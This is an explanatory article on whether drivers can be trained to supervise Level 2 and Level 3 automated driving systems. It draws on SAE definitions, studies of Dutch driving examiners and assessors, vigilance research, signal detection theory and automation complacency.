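# Should Drivers Be Trained to Monitor Automated Driving Systems?

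## What automated driving asks of the driver

Driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for minutes or hours at a stretch. Most private buyers in 2026 get a version that still needs a person in the driver's seat to monitor it and correct its mistakes. Monitoring means continuously watching the road and the automation, without steering or braking, to notice when they must step in.

Suppose a car has driven itself along a motorway for an hour, keeping its lane, holding its distance from the lorry ahead and slowing for traffic. It then reaches roadworks where the old white lines still show beside the temporary ones, and it starts to follow the old lines towards a barrier. No alarm sounds, because the software has not detected a problem. After an hour with nothing to do, the driver has to see what is happening, understand it and turn the wheel, in a car travelling at 130 km/h, or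 36 metres every second.

Specialists disagree about whether training can prepare people for that moment. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues point out in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that traditional driver training and examination leave out skills such as understanding how a system performs and managing the change of control. Some experts want instruction to cover these skills, while others doubt that most people can learn the job well enough to be given it.

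### Who steers, who watches and who is the fallback

Carmakers and regulators place these systems on a six-step scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). SAE International, an engineers' association, and the International Organization for Standardization define the levels in a joint standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 1 to 4 differ in how the driver and the system divide three tasks: steering and controlling the speed, watching for things that need a response, and acting as the fallback, which means taking over when the automation fails or reaches the edge of its permitted conditions. Those conditions might be motorway driving in fair weather below 60 km/h.

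| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | What the person must do while the system is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver | Drive, with help |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Monitor at all times and step in unprompted |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | The person in the seat | Stay ready to take over |
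| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Nothing |

Level 2 automation requires the driver to monitor it for as long as it is on. The system can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on a road, and the driver has to handle the rest. SAE International (2021) tells drivers in its consumer chart: "You must constantly supervise these support features."

At Level 3, the person may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals. SAE International uses a fire alarm to illustrate the difference between monitoring and readiness, since people can notice an alarm without watching it. Level 4 requires neither. If the person is asleep when the motorway ends, the car stops itself in a reasonably safe way.

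The levels describe how duties are divided between the person and the system, though they are easily misread as grades of ability. The manufacturer assigns each feature a level and defines its proper use. Someone who reads email while using a Level 2 system is still the driver and is neglecting the job, even if nothing goes wrong. A level applies only to the feature in use. One car can offer features at several levels, so a person's duties may change during a single trip, and the person has to know which ones apply.

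### The take-over request

A take-over request is a signal from the car for the driver to resume control. SAE calls it a "request to intervene" and places it at Level 3. The system issues the request when it detects a fault in itself or finds that it is about to leave its permitted conditions, and it keeps driving long enough for an orderly handover. If a radar sensor fails, for instance, the car may slow down and keep driving for several seconds while the driver looks up, works out the situation and takes the wheel.

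Such requests need not be rare. UN Regulation 157 governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems on roads that physically separate opposing traffic. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and night-time among the conditions that fall outside what these systems may handle, each of which triggers a request. The regulation at first capped speed at 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to safety.

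Even at Level 3, some emergencies occur without a request to take over. SAE International expects the person to feel a tyre burst and the car pull to one side, and to respond, but not to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

At Level 2, the driver cannot count on being asked to take over. If a camera fails, the feature may switch off and display a message, but software cannot warn of an event it does not recognise. If the feature misses an event because of its design limits, SAE does not class this as a system failure, so the car in the roadworks may be working as designed.

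### The component tasks of monitoring

SAE divides watching the road into detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response. It uses "supervise" for the whole job, including the response. In practice, the driver has to repeatedly scan, recognise a failure, decide and act.

Scanning takes in the road ahead, the mirrors and the display that shows whether the system is on. It allows for some glances away. SAE accepts that people driving ordinary cars still watch well enough when they glance away to read signs or adjust the heating. When the automation is steering, the difficulty is judging how long a glance away is safe.

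To recognise a failure, the driver has to compare what the car is doing with what it should be doing. This requires a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the system does, when it fails and who is responsible for each task. For the first half-second, a car that has begun to follow the wrong lines looks much like one making a small correction.

The driver must decide whether to step in or let the system handle the problem. Stepping in early is slightly inconvenient, but waiting leaves less time to intervene effectively. To act, the driver must steer or brake by the right amount, possibly with hands that were off the wheel, and know which movements switch the system off. A simple example from SAE involves all four tasks. A driver notices in a bend that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its set distance from the vehicle in front, and brakes.

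Bazilinskyy and colleagues looked at how skilled people approach the role. They put eight Dutch driving assessors, professionals who train future examiners, into a car that appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams. A hidden human did the driving, while each assessor sat in the back at a dummy steering wheel, with a live view of the road on a screen. The simulated system was Level 3, and the researchers told the assessors that they did not have to keep their eyes on the road. They generally kept watching anyway. From transcripts of what the assessors said as they rode, the researchers, using a large language model, drew out five requirements:

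- assessing the surroundings immediately
- understanding the cause of what is happening
- stepping in early to keep traffic flowing
- staying engaged as a supervisor
- being physically comfortable with the controls and aware of which mode is on

This is a useful expert description of the job, and it adds to the four tasks, because the assessors also wanted to know why the car was doing what it did. It is weak evidence of how ordinary drivers behave, because there were only eight participants, all used to watching traffic professionally, and the drives were short. The researchers had also asked them to talk continuously about what they saw, which would keep almost anyone attentive.

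### What is on the road in late 2026

The most prominent system is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes, makes turns and works on city streets. It is a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible at all times. One Uber driver in San Francisco estimates using it about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Earlier versions checked for a hand on the steering wheel, but Tesla now uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road.

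Tesla added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). The company cautions that none of the features can replace an attentive driver. In Europe the product is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the change to German objections that the old name was misleading. The US road-safety regulator is investigating cases in which Teslas with the system on ran red lights or drove against the direction of traffic. The investigation began with six reports of crashes at red lights, four of them involving injuries. Osmonbekov reports that the regulator is asking whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, the same problem that arises at roadworks.

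Rival products put the driver in the same position. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must stay attentive, and they confirm a lane change with a glance. Mercedes-Benz is launching a hands-free motorway system with the same top speed, in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the US during 2027. Its MB.Drive Assist Pro covers whole journeys, including city traffic. That system is already available in China and reaches Germany and the US in the first half of 2027, according to Ashby's *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (2026). DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, compares the motorway system to General Motors' Super Cruise and notes that drivers using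 MB.Drive Assist Pro must keep their hands on the wheel. Some of these products carry labels such as "Level 2++", but SAE's scale has no such level, and drivers have the same duties as at Level 2 whether or not they can take their hands off the wheel.

Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3, at least for now. BMW's Personal Pilot let drivers read email in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, but BMW planned to drop it from the 7 Series when it updated the model in April 2026. Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* describes Drive Pilot as the "first and only" certified Level 3 product for drivers in the US, where Mercedes limited it to 40 mph and to California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto. The systems were expensive and seldom usable. BMW's head of research and development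 said in March 2026 that demand was not yet enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026), which also reports that Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025.

Carmakers are still developing Level 3 systems. Mercedes is working on one for speeds up to 81 mph. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system first in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 road tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and wants the technology ready by 2027 (People's Daily Online, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026). BYD is testing at up to 120 km/h, and one of its executives has suggested that sales could start in 2028 (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). China's first mandatory safety standard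 for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). Level 4 exists mainly in taxi services such as Waymo's, whose cars carry passengers within mapped areas and have no driver to train.

The retreat from Level 3 matters more to the training question than the plans do. BMW once offered a €6,000 system that let drivers look away in traffic jams. Its replacement drives at full motorway speed but requires constant watching, and electrive estimates that it will cost about €1,450. As a result, more people will probably be monitoring automated systems, and at higher speeds.

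### How drivers learn the job now

Drivers mostly learn to use automated driving systems as they drive. The car comes with a manual, and a dealer may explain the buttons at the sale, but drivers learn much of the rest by trial and error. A 2023 workshop at the University of Wisconsin treated this as typical and considered whether designers could make trial and error safer. *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) summarises the workshop, which brought together 21 people from universities, research organisations, industry, government and advocacy groups.

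The participants tried to separate consumer education, training and learning. They described education as providing resources and content, training as a structured way of conveying information, and learning as depending largely on the approach taken. They did not settle the boundaries, but a workable division follows from what they said. Education is material that a driver can consult, such as a manual or a video. Training is organised instruction, with or without practice in a car or simulator. Learning by use is what a driver comes to believe and do by driving with the system on, which can be wrong.

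Drivers learn by using the system, whether or not anyone plans for it. The workshop participants worried that bad habits form within the first few hours, so a lesson at the first service appointment may come too late. A dealer's explanation to the buyer may never reach the rest of the household, someone who rents the car or its second owner. Software updates can also change a system after its driver has got used to it. The participants compared driver education to a museum exhibit, because someone has to design it well and someone has to get people to come.

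They also asked for more research on the gap between knowing about a system and using that knowledge when it is needed. A driver may know that the system can have trouble with roadworks and still be looking elsewhere when the car reaches them.

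## Why driving examiners advised against training drivers to monitor

In 2018, eleven Dutch driving examiners discussed automated driving with researchers from Delft University of Technology. They wanted drivers to understand their cars better, but advised against relying on drivers to monitor the automation. Examiners have some firsthand experience of monitoring because their job is similar to that of a Level 2 car's driver. They watch both the road and a candidate who may not be fit to drive alone, and step in if something goes wrong.

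### The meeting of September 2018

*A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports on the meeting, which took place on 11 September 2018 and lasted about two hours. The CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests, recruited the examiners. The researchers opened with a short introduction to meaningful human control, roughly the idea that an automated system should respond to human reasons and that some person should be able to answer for what it does. They had prepared questions, such as what kind of handover between car and driver would preserve this control, but the examiners needed little prompting.

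The published account rests on minutes and on the lead author's memory of the day. It quotes none of the examiners, so a reader cannot tell how a point came up or who pressed it. The researchers counted a point as a consensus when all eleven agreed, and they report four:

1. New driver assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, reach the market with too little instruction, and drivers need to understand what the systems do.
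2. The systems should be intuitive, easy and fun to use.
3. "Automation surprise", when a car does something its driver did not expect or did not know it could do, is a serious safety problem.
4. Nobody should aim to have drivers monitor their automated driving systems.

Drivers should not brake at the first beep of a parking sensor, but the examiners found that many do not know this. They feared that people who do not understand warnings will at some point stop responding to them. They did not blame the drivers, who often get no instruction when they buy a car, and they could not name anyone, from the designer to the dealer, who was responsible for providing it. As an example of automation surprise, they described a driver who leaves the motorway with adaptive cruise control still on. The car speeds up on the exit road because the heavy traffic that was slowing it down is gone.

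The first of these worries has independent support. In its 2019 report *Wie stuurt?* ("Who is steering?"), the Dutch Safety Board warned of immature assistance systems and of drivers who knew too little about them. The Dutch government recalled this warning in a letter of May 2026 (source: 1848).

The group disagreed about how drivers should learn to use the systems and whether to reorganise the SAE levels around what people find hard. Examiners grade candidates on driving independently, performing special manoeuvres and assessing situations, and some wanted to classify automated cars in a similar way. They complained that automation first takes over steering and braking, which people manage easily, and leaves them the difficult parts. A driver who loses the basic skills might then fail at the difficult parts too. Others doubted that the skill for special manoeuvres would fade, and Heikoop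 and colleagues knew of no experiments that had settled the question for automated driving.

### The argument against training everyone

The passage on monitoring runs to only a few sentences. Its reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Examiners monitor candidates as part of their work.
2. They find this very demanding, and it requires extensive training.
3. Monitoring an automated car is the same type of task.
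4. It is not viable to train everyone for this type of task.
5. So cars should not depend on their drivers to monitor them.

The first two steps are the examiners' testimony about their own work, and there is little reason to doubt it. Kharkwal (2023) describes their ten-week training in *Introducing ADAS Evaluation into a Driving Exam*, a master's thesis at Delft. Trainees sit tests on traffic law and vehicle technology in the second and third weeks, and from the sixth they practise intervening, giving directions and recognising deviant behaviour in simulated exams. To qualify, they conduct five 55-minute exams in front of an independent auditor. An experienced colleague then accompanies them for their first year.

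Drivers of Level 2 cars don't need much of that programme, such as learning to mark people against a national standard or give directions, so training them only to monitor would take less than ten weeks. Even so, the part about watching and intervening, together with a year of accompanied work, is far more than any car buyer is likely to accept.

The third step is the weakest, because the group seems to have taken it for granted. Staying alert is harder for the driver than for the examiner. Learners make mistakes often enough to keep an examiner alert, and the driving part of a Dutch test lasts about 35 minutes. A good automated system may go for many hours without a serious error. An examiner's training prepares people for frequent, varied mistakes over a short period, and it may do little for someone waiting for a rare mistake during a long drive. If so, the examiners' conclusion could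 be right even though it rests on a loose comparison.

The fourth step is the claim that training *everyone* is not viable, which could mean two things. One is that a long course for millions of licence holders would cost too much, in which case a short course, or a special licence for the people who buy these cars, might still be worth having. The other is that many people could not learn to monitor well however long they practised, in which case no course would be enough. Heikoop and colleagues do not record which the examiners meant. Either way, the claim leaves open whether some drivers could learn.

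The last step also assumes that no other measure, such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking, would make ordinary drivers' monitoring safe enough, and the group did not show this. The argument gives good reason to doubt that every driver could monitor to an examiner's standard, but it does not show that a modest amount of training would be useless.

### What the researchers added

Some of the stronger language is the researchers' own, such as calling the role expected of drivers "misplaced" in their discussion of the results. They argue that drivers learn to handle a moving vehicle, not to supervise an autonomous one, and that people are unsuited to watching uneventful situations for long. The first reason alone would support changing the training, so only the second counts against training drivers to monitor. For the second, the researchers rely on laboratory studies of vigilance,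 though the examiners also spoke from experience about how hard it is to stay watchful.

The researchers did not reject training either. They list six responses that others had proposed: avoid, reduce or change the supervising, or train, support or inform the driver who does it. They say nobody yet knows which is best, and they ask for a study of whether training in driver assistance is feasible. One practical obstacle was the number of systems, since Wikipedia listed 36 kinds in December 2019. They also warn that the paper's conclusions are their own, not the examiners', so it would be a misquotation to write that Dutch examiners say the driver's role is misplaced, although all eleven did oppose having drivers monitor.

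### The wish to drop Levels 3 and 4

The examiners also thought Levels 3 and 4 "ill-defined" and recommended removing both. Heikoop and colleagues attribute this to the growing monitoring role these levels give the human driver.

This reverses the SAE definitions, under which the system watches the road at Levels 3 and 4 and the driver must watch it at Level 2. Removing Levels 3 and 4 would leave a jump from Level 2 to Level 5, eliminating the levels meant to relieve the driver of continuous monitoring while keeping the one that depends on it. BMW's replacement of a Level 3 traffic-jam system with a Level 2 motorway system is a small example.

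It is hard to say whose mistake this was. The examiners may have used "monitoring" loosely, to include staying ready to take over, which would explain their objection to Level 3 but not to Level 4. Researchers were also imprecise about Level 4. In *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving*, Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues (2017) wrote that drivers at that level would still be expected to resume control when needed, even if they were not liable. The minutes may also have oversimplified the discussion, since the group supposedly agreed to delete two of the levels but disagreed about whether the levels needed an overhaul.

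The objection should be applied to the systems its reasons fit, whatever labels it uses. The examiners objected to making people watch a machine that does the driving, which is an objection to Level 2. There is a separate case against Level 3, about how quickly someone who has been reading can take over, but the examiners' experience is less relevant to it because their job requires them to keep watching the road.

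### Learning by experience or in classes

The examiners disagreed about how drivers should learn, which shows that they were not against training as such. Some thought drivers could learn only by repeated exposure. In their view, the software's decisions at higher levels of automation are a "black box" that nobody can explain in advance, so drivers have to find out what the car tends to do by using it. Others wanted classes first, to take drivers through the system's decisions step by step so that they could anticipate trouble on the road.

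Both camps were talking about understanding a system, which differs from keeping watch over it for an hour. The examiners seem to have thought that drivers should learn why adaptive cruise control accelerates on an exit road, but that no lesson will keep them attentive on a quiet motorway. Dutch policy has so far acted mainly on the first view. Since 1 April 2026 the theory exam for a car licence has covered how driver assistance systems work, under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), a ministerial regulation in the official gazette. During the consultation one member of the public asked whether knowing what abbreviations such as PCC (predictive cruise control) stand for makes someone a good driver. The ministry replied that new drivers must understand what the systems do and should apply that knowledge in their driving lessons.

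The three examiners Kharkwal interviewed later, in 2023, all thought proper education and training in driver assistance essential, and two wanted more of it before the test. One of the three, who managed the people who train examiners of professional drivers, was disappointed by the statement in a CBR position paper that testing these systems would not be possible in the next few years. Kharkwal also drew up a checklist for examiners, which includes whether the candidate monitors the car's systems and stays aware of the surroundings.

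After a trial with one examiner and one driver, Kharkwal removed two items from the checklist. "Does not engage in secondary activities" was dropped because candidates have little chance to become distracted during an exam, and responding to unexpected system failures was dropped because examiners could not test it safely and realistically. Drivers would most need to stay attentive and respond to failures when a Level 2 car follows the wrong lines through roadworks. An exam can check that someone knows how to monitor, but half an hour of supervised driving reveals little about whether they will keep doing it.

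### The researchers who expected training to change

Three years before the Dutch meeting, a different group of experts was more hopeful about training. In April and May 2015, Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed twelve researchers who study how people use automated vehicles and had 19 years' experience on average. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and followed a list of 35 questions. The interviewees then revised the summaries of their views and became co-authors of the paper. One of its conclusions is that driver training programmes may have to change so that people can use automated vehicles safely.

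Marjan Hagenzieker, a professor of traffic safety who later co-wrote the study of the examiners, argued that a person in a car that sometimes needs them to intervene has to be both driver and supervisor, and that the two roles require different skills. People who spend more time supervising also drive less by hand, so their driving gets worse. Hagenzieker concluded that new programmes should keep up ordinary driving skills and teach people how to supervise. Nick Reed, then at the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, wanted researchers to work out how to teach drivers what a system can do and how they should respond.

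Most of the researchers shared the examiners' doubt about monitoring. Karel Brookhuis expected training and licensing to "change dramatically", but also said that people are poor at monitoring, which he considered a major weakness of automated vehicles, above all at Level 2. Marieke Martens said "I do not believe in SAE Level 2", because drivers cannot attend to the road and the automation for long periods, and thought it suitable only for testing by experts or technicians. Klaus Bengler found constant monitoring unrealistic and suggested working out how long a driver could safely look away. Neville Stanton preferred automation that stays in the background and catches the driver's errors, rather than having the driver monitor the automation.

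The researchers also had doubts about Level 3, and theirs were more to the point than the examiners'. Reed thought it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert and quickly grasp the situation after a take-over request. Maxime Flament pointed out that anyone relieved of driving, even briefly, will find something else to do. Flament therefore argued that carmakers would not sell such a system unless it could bring itself to safety when the driver failed to respond. Jan Andersson thought going straight to Level 5 would bring the most benefit, a view similar to the examiners' wish to skip levels, but expected the industry to move gradually.

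So the two groups disagreed less about people's abilities than about how to respond to them. If cars that need monitoring are coming anyway, some training is better than none, and a researcher can recommend it without believing it will work well. The examiners were asking whether anyone should build such cars in the first place. That question soon became moot, because Tesla introduced Autopilot, which allowed minutes of hands-free driving, in October 2015, a few months after the interviews.

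### Eight assessors in a car with a hidden driver

Unlike the two discussions, the study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran in November 2024 involved watching people monitor, with the eight driving assessors and the hidden driver described earlier. This "Wizard-of-Oz" design let them study behaviour in real traffic jams without relying on experimental software for anyone's safety.

The assessors were free to look away but mostly kept watching. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for them, and another described checking the mirrors to be ready to act if the system did not. There were exceptions, such as a participant who briefly looked at a phone. The assessors also took control 43 times without being asked, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up traffic.

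This shows that experienced professionals can actively supervise an apparently automated car, and will do so even when they do not have to. It fits the examiners' claim that monitoring is a skill people can acquire through their work. But there was no comparison group of ordinary drivers, so it does not show that the work made the difference. People who like watching traffic may be more likely to become examiners.

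The rides made watching easier than it would be on an ordinary journey. The main part of a session averaged 73 minutes, which is long enough for attention to flag, but the experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent take-over requests across the eight participants. Four of the urgent requests followed a non-urgent one that had gone unanswered. Each participant therefore received a new request about every seven minutes on average, which gave them a reason to look up, and there were also 43 voluntary take-overs across the group. The assessors also had to keep track of the route, because the system did not follow the navigation and they had to take over for motorway exits.

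An experimenter also sat beside them and reminded them to keep thinking aloud. The information form had told them that this was a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, so at least some may have known that a person was driving. It is hard to say how this affected them. They might have relaxed because they trusted the hidden driver, or felt obliged to supervise because they were taking part in an experiment on supervision.

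The participants doubted that others would behave as they did. One attributed the constant alertness to *beroepsdeformatie*, the habit of carrying one's profession into everything else. Another thought ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often, and said the set-up "tempts me to not look around". Bazilinskyy and colleagues agree. They treat the assessors' conduct as an ideal against which to measure candidates and warn against using it to predict what average drivers will do, citing evidence that new users of Level 2 systems increasingly do other things at the wheel over time.

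Based on that ideal, the researchers propose that drivers should have to show they can supervise actively before they may use a Level 3 system, much as pilots master manual flight before they learn to manage an advanced autopilot. They accept that a Dutch driving test of about 30 minutes could not establish whether a candidate can sustain attention, and they would leave that mainly to training. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 advice, since the examiners thought such training was not viable for everyone. The proposal also leaves out Level 2 cars. If a supervision test is worth having, it should start with them, because they are far more common than Level 3 cars and need supervision all the time, whereas a Level 3 driver may look away.

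### How far small groups of experts can settle the matter

The groups were small, with eleven examiners, twelve researchers and eight assessors. If 24% of all Dutch examiners disagreed with the advice on monitoring, a random sample of eleven would still unanimously agree with it about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹). The actual examiners volunteered rather than being randomly selected, and they heard one another's opinions before anyone recorded a consensus. Heikoop and colleagues call them representative of Dutch examiners but give no figures on their age or experience.

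The studies also share several researchers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Hagenzieker gave an interview in 2015, co-wrote the 2020 paper and chaired the committee for Kharkwal's thesis. Heikoop led the 2020 study, supervised the thesis at the CBR and co-wrote the 2026 study as a CBR employee. Martens appears in both the 2015 interviews and the 2026 study, and Joost de Winter co-authored both. This overlap is not improper, as it is a small field in a small country.

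A larger sample would help with only some of the claims. Examiners know how tiring their own work is and what candidates misunderstand about their cars, so even eleven of them are worth hearing on those points. They have no special knowledge of how fast an untrained person's attention declines on an empty motorway, or how much a few hours' practice would improve it, and surveying every examiner in the Netherlands would not change that. Kyriakidis and colleagues raised a related problem in their own field. A 1951 report on air traffic control had already concluded that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors", and they asked why researchers were still saying much the same thing more than sixty years later. When experts repeat a claim, they add little to the evidence unless someone has tested it in the meantime. Experimenters have been testing claims about vigilance since the 1940s.

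## Why attention fails during monitoring, and how far practice helps

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen, who watched radar screens for hours, were missing the rare echoes from German submarines. In his laboratory version of the task, published in 1948, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep drop in their accuracy during the first half-hour, followed by a slower decline.

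People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues use "vigilance" for watching in which little happens, and give the example of driving down a long, straight highway with minimal traffic. City driving at rush hour needs a more intense kind of attention, because something always requires a response. Many Level 2 systems are used on motorways, so they take over the steering where it is already hard to stay watchful.

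Mackworth's curve is an average, and an individual's decline seldom follows it closely. Some experiments find no decrement at all. In one study, people checking mammograms did not get worse at spotting signs of cancer over time, perhaps because the stakes were high. Hancock argues that laboratories produce the decrement by making people keep a watch they did not choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers' detection of critical events also declines in realistic studies of automated driving. Even if Hancock is right, his argument gives little reason to expect better monitoring in Level 2 cars, which also impose a watch on people who might prefer to do something else.

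### Exhaustion, boredom and wandering thoughts

Researchers still disagree about why attention fails during monitoring. Some think that watching is hard work and drains a limited mental resource faster than it can recover. They point out that performance tends to fall more over time when the signal is harder to tell from the background or the observer is short of sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people also had to hold locations in memory. If this explanation is right, practice could help a little by making failures easier to recognise and so less tiring to look for, but rest should help more.

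The opposing view is that monitoring gives people too little to do. In *Thematic Issue*, an editorial on automated driving, Stanton describes a version of this view in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the task demands less. Automation then does not leave the driver with spare capacity for monitoring, and when the car suddenly needs help, the driver's capacity takes time to recover. In one simulator experiment that Stanton describes, drivers who had played a game on a tablet seemed better prepared to take control than drivers who had monitored the road, provided they had enough time. This suggests that being told to sit and watch leaves people poorly prepared to act, but it doesn't justify playing games in a Level 2 car, where the driver may get two or three seconds and no warning.

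A third explanation is that attention shifts to mind-wandering. People report more thoughts unrelated to the task the longer they keep watch. In the "resource-control" version of the theory, the amount of attention stays constant, but the mind drifts to its own concerns by default and the ability to keep attention on the task weakens. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the support for the theory as initial and note that the theory does not fully explain why control should weaken. A related idea is that people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing to watch against whatever else they could be doing.

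The first two explanations may both be right at different levels of demand. In one experiment, performance declined markedly over time under light and heavy mental loads but not under a moderate load, although other studies have not always reproduced this.

None of the explanations attributes the problem to a lack of knowledge, which fits the examiners' doubt that lessons could keep drivers attentive. The measures that Hemmerich and colleagues list as helpful mostly change the task or the working conditions. They include rest periods, control over the pace, a more engaging task, and rewards, though rewards helped only briefly. Without such measures, a person whose vigilance is declining becomes prone to distraction and drowsiness, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, and a driver is then likely to turn to something other than driving.

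Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, which involves deciding whether something is the rare event that matters, from arousal vigilance, which involves reacting fast to a signal that always calls for the same response. A Level 2 driver mainly needs executive vigilance, because there is no alert when the car steers wrongly. Responding to a take-over request at Level 3 is closer to arousal vigilance. Caffeine, exercise and brain stimulation affect the two differently, so a method that improves responses to an alarm may do little to help a driver notice a problem without one.

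### Missing the signal or demanding more proof

Someone may detect fewer events after an hour of monitoring for at least two reasons. They may have become worse at telling events from the background, or they may have started to require more evidence before responding. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. In a Level 2 car, a hit is intervening when the car is about to make an error, and a false alarm is intervening when the car would have handled the situation.

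The theory assumes that each moment gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies at random around one average when nothing is wrong and around a higher average when something is. The observer responds whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. If H is the proportion of real events that the observer reports and F is the proportion of uneventful moments that the observer wrongly reports, then

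d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them, and a higher value means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

Suppose an observer starts a monitoring session with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and an hour later the hit rate has fallen to 75%. That drop means different things depending on whether the false-alarm rate has also changed.

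| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| An hour later, if false alarms stay the same | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| An hour later, if false alarms also fall | 0.75 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.83 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, sensitivity has dropped, meaning the observer has more trouble telling events from non-events. c also rises, but only because the midpoint has moved. The unchanged false-alarm rate means that the observer still demands as much evidence as before. If false alarms fall to 1%, sensitivity is almost unchanged, and the observer now demands more evidence before reporting an event.

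Training could more plausibly correct the criterion, because a strict criterion is partly a judgement about what is likely and what is at stake. The best setting for an observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors down is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

where p is the proportion of moments that contain a real event. If p is 1 in 100 and both errors cost the same, an observer with a d′ of 2.93 should set c at 1.57, and will then catch only 46% of the events. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best value of c is 0, and the observer catches 93%, while responding needlessly to 7% of the uneventful moments. People in a laboratory who learn that double jumps are rare, and that missing one has no consequences, are being fairly sensible if they become stricter. On the road the costs are very unequal, and an instructor can explain this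 and have drivers practise stepping in while they are still unsure.

Sensitivity (d′) is harder to improve. A driver who has never seen a car follow the wrong lane markings can learn what that looks like, which should raise d′ at the start of a drive. It is less clear why that would stop d′ from falling as the drive goes on.

An observer may also lapse, briefly ceasing to pay attention at all. Even a lenient criterion doesn't help during a lapse, because the observer isn't taking in the evidence. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one analysis that traced the decrement to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies using the same method found robust effects only for the criterion and for lapses. A training course might correct the criterion, but it may do less to prevent lapses, which are what one would expect from boredom or a wandering mind.

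### Complacency, and training with failures

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far, as when a car has driven well for months. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the review usually cited on the subject, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the others compete with the automation for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

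The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. A driver who sees the car heading for a barrier but waits because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that teams are prone to it as well as individuals.

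This is discouraging, though "prevent" is a high standard, and more practice with a system that works is likely to make people trust it more. Training might work better if it let people see the system fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group checked for faults more carefully afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and just as likely to act on a wrong one.

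So a trainee who learns from a failure may learn only about that kind of failure. Another process-control experiment suggests that the lesson can even mislead. Participants trained with an aid that was reliable, one that sometimes missed faults, or one that sometimes misdiagnosed them, and took a three-hour test a week later. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed a very strong bias toward accepting its diagnosis when it was wrong. They may have concluded that they could trust the aid whenever it reported a fault. The differences in trust that training had created also disappeared during the test.

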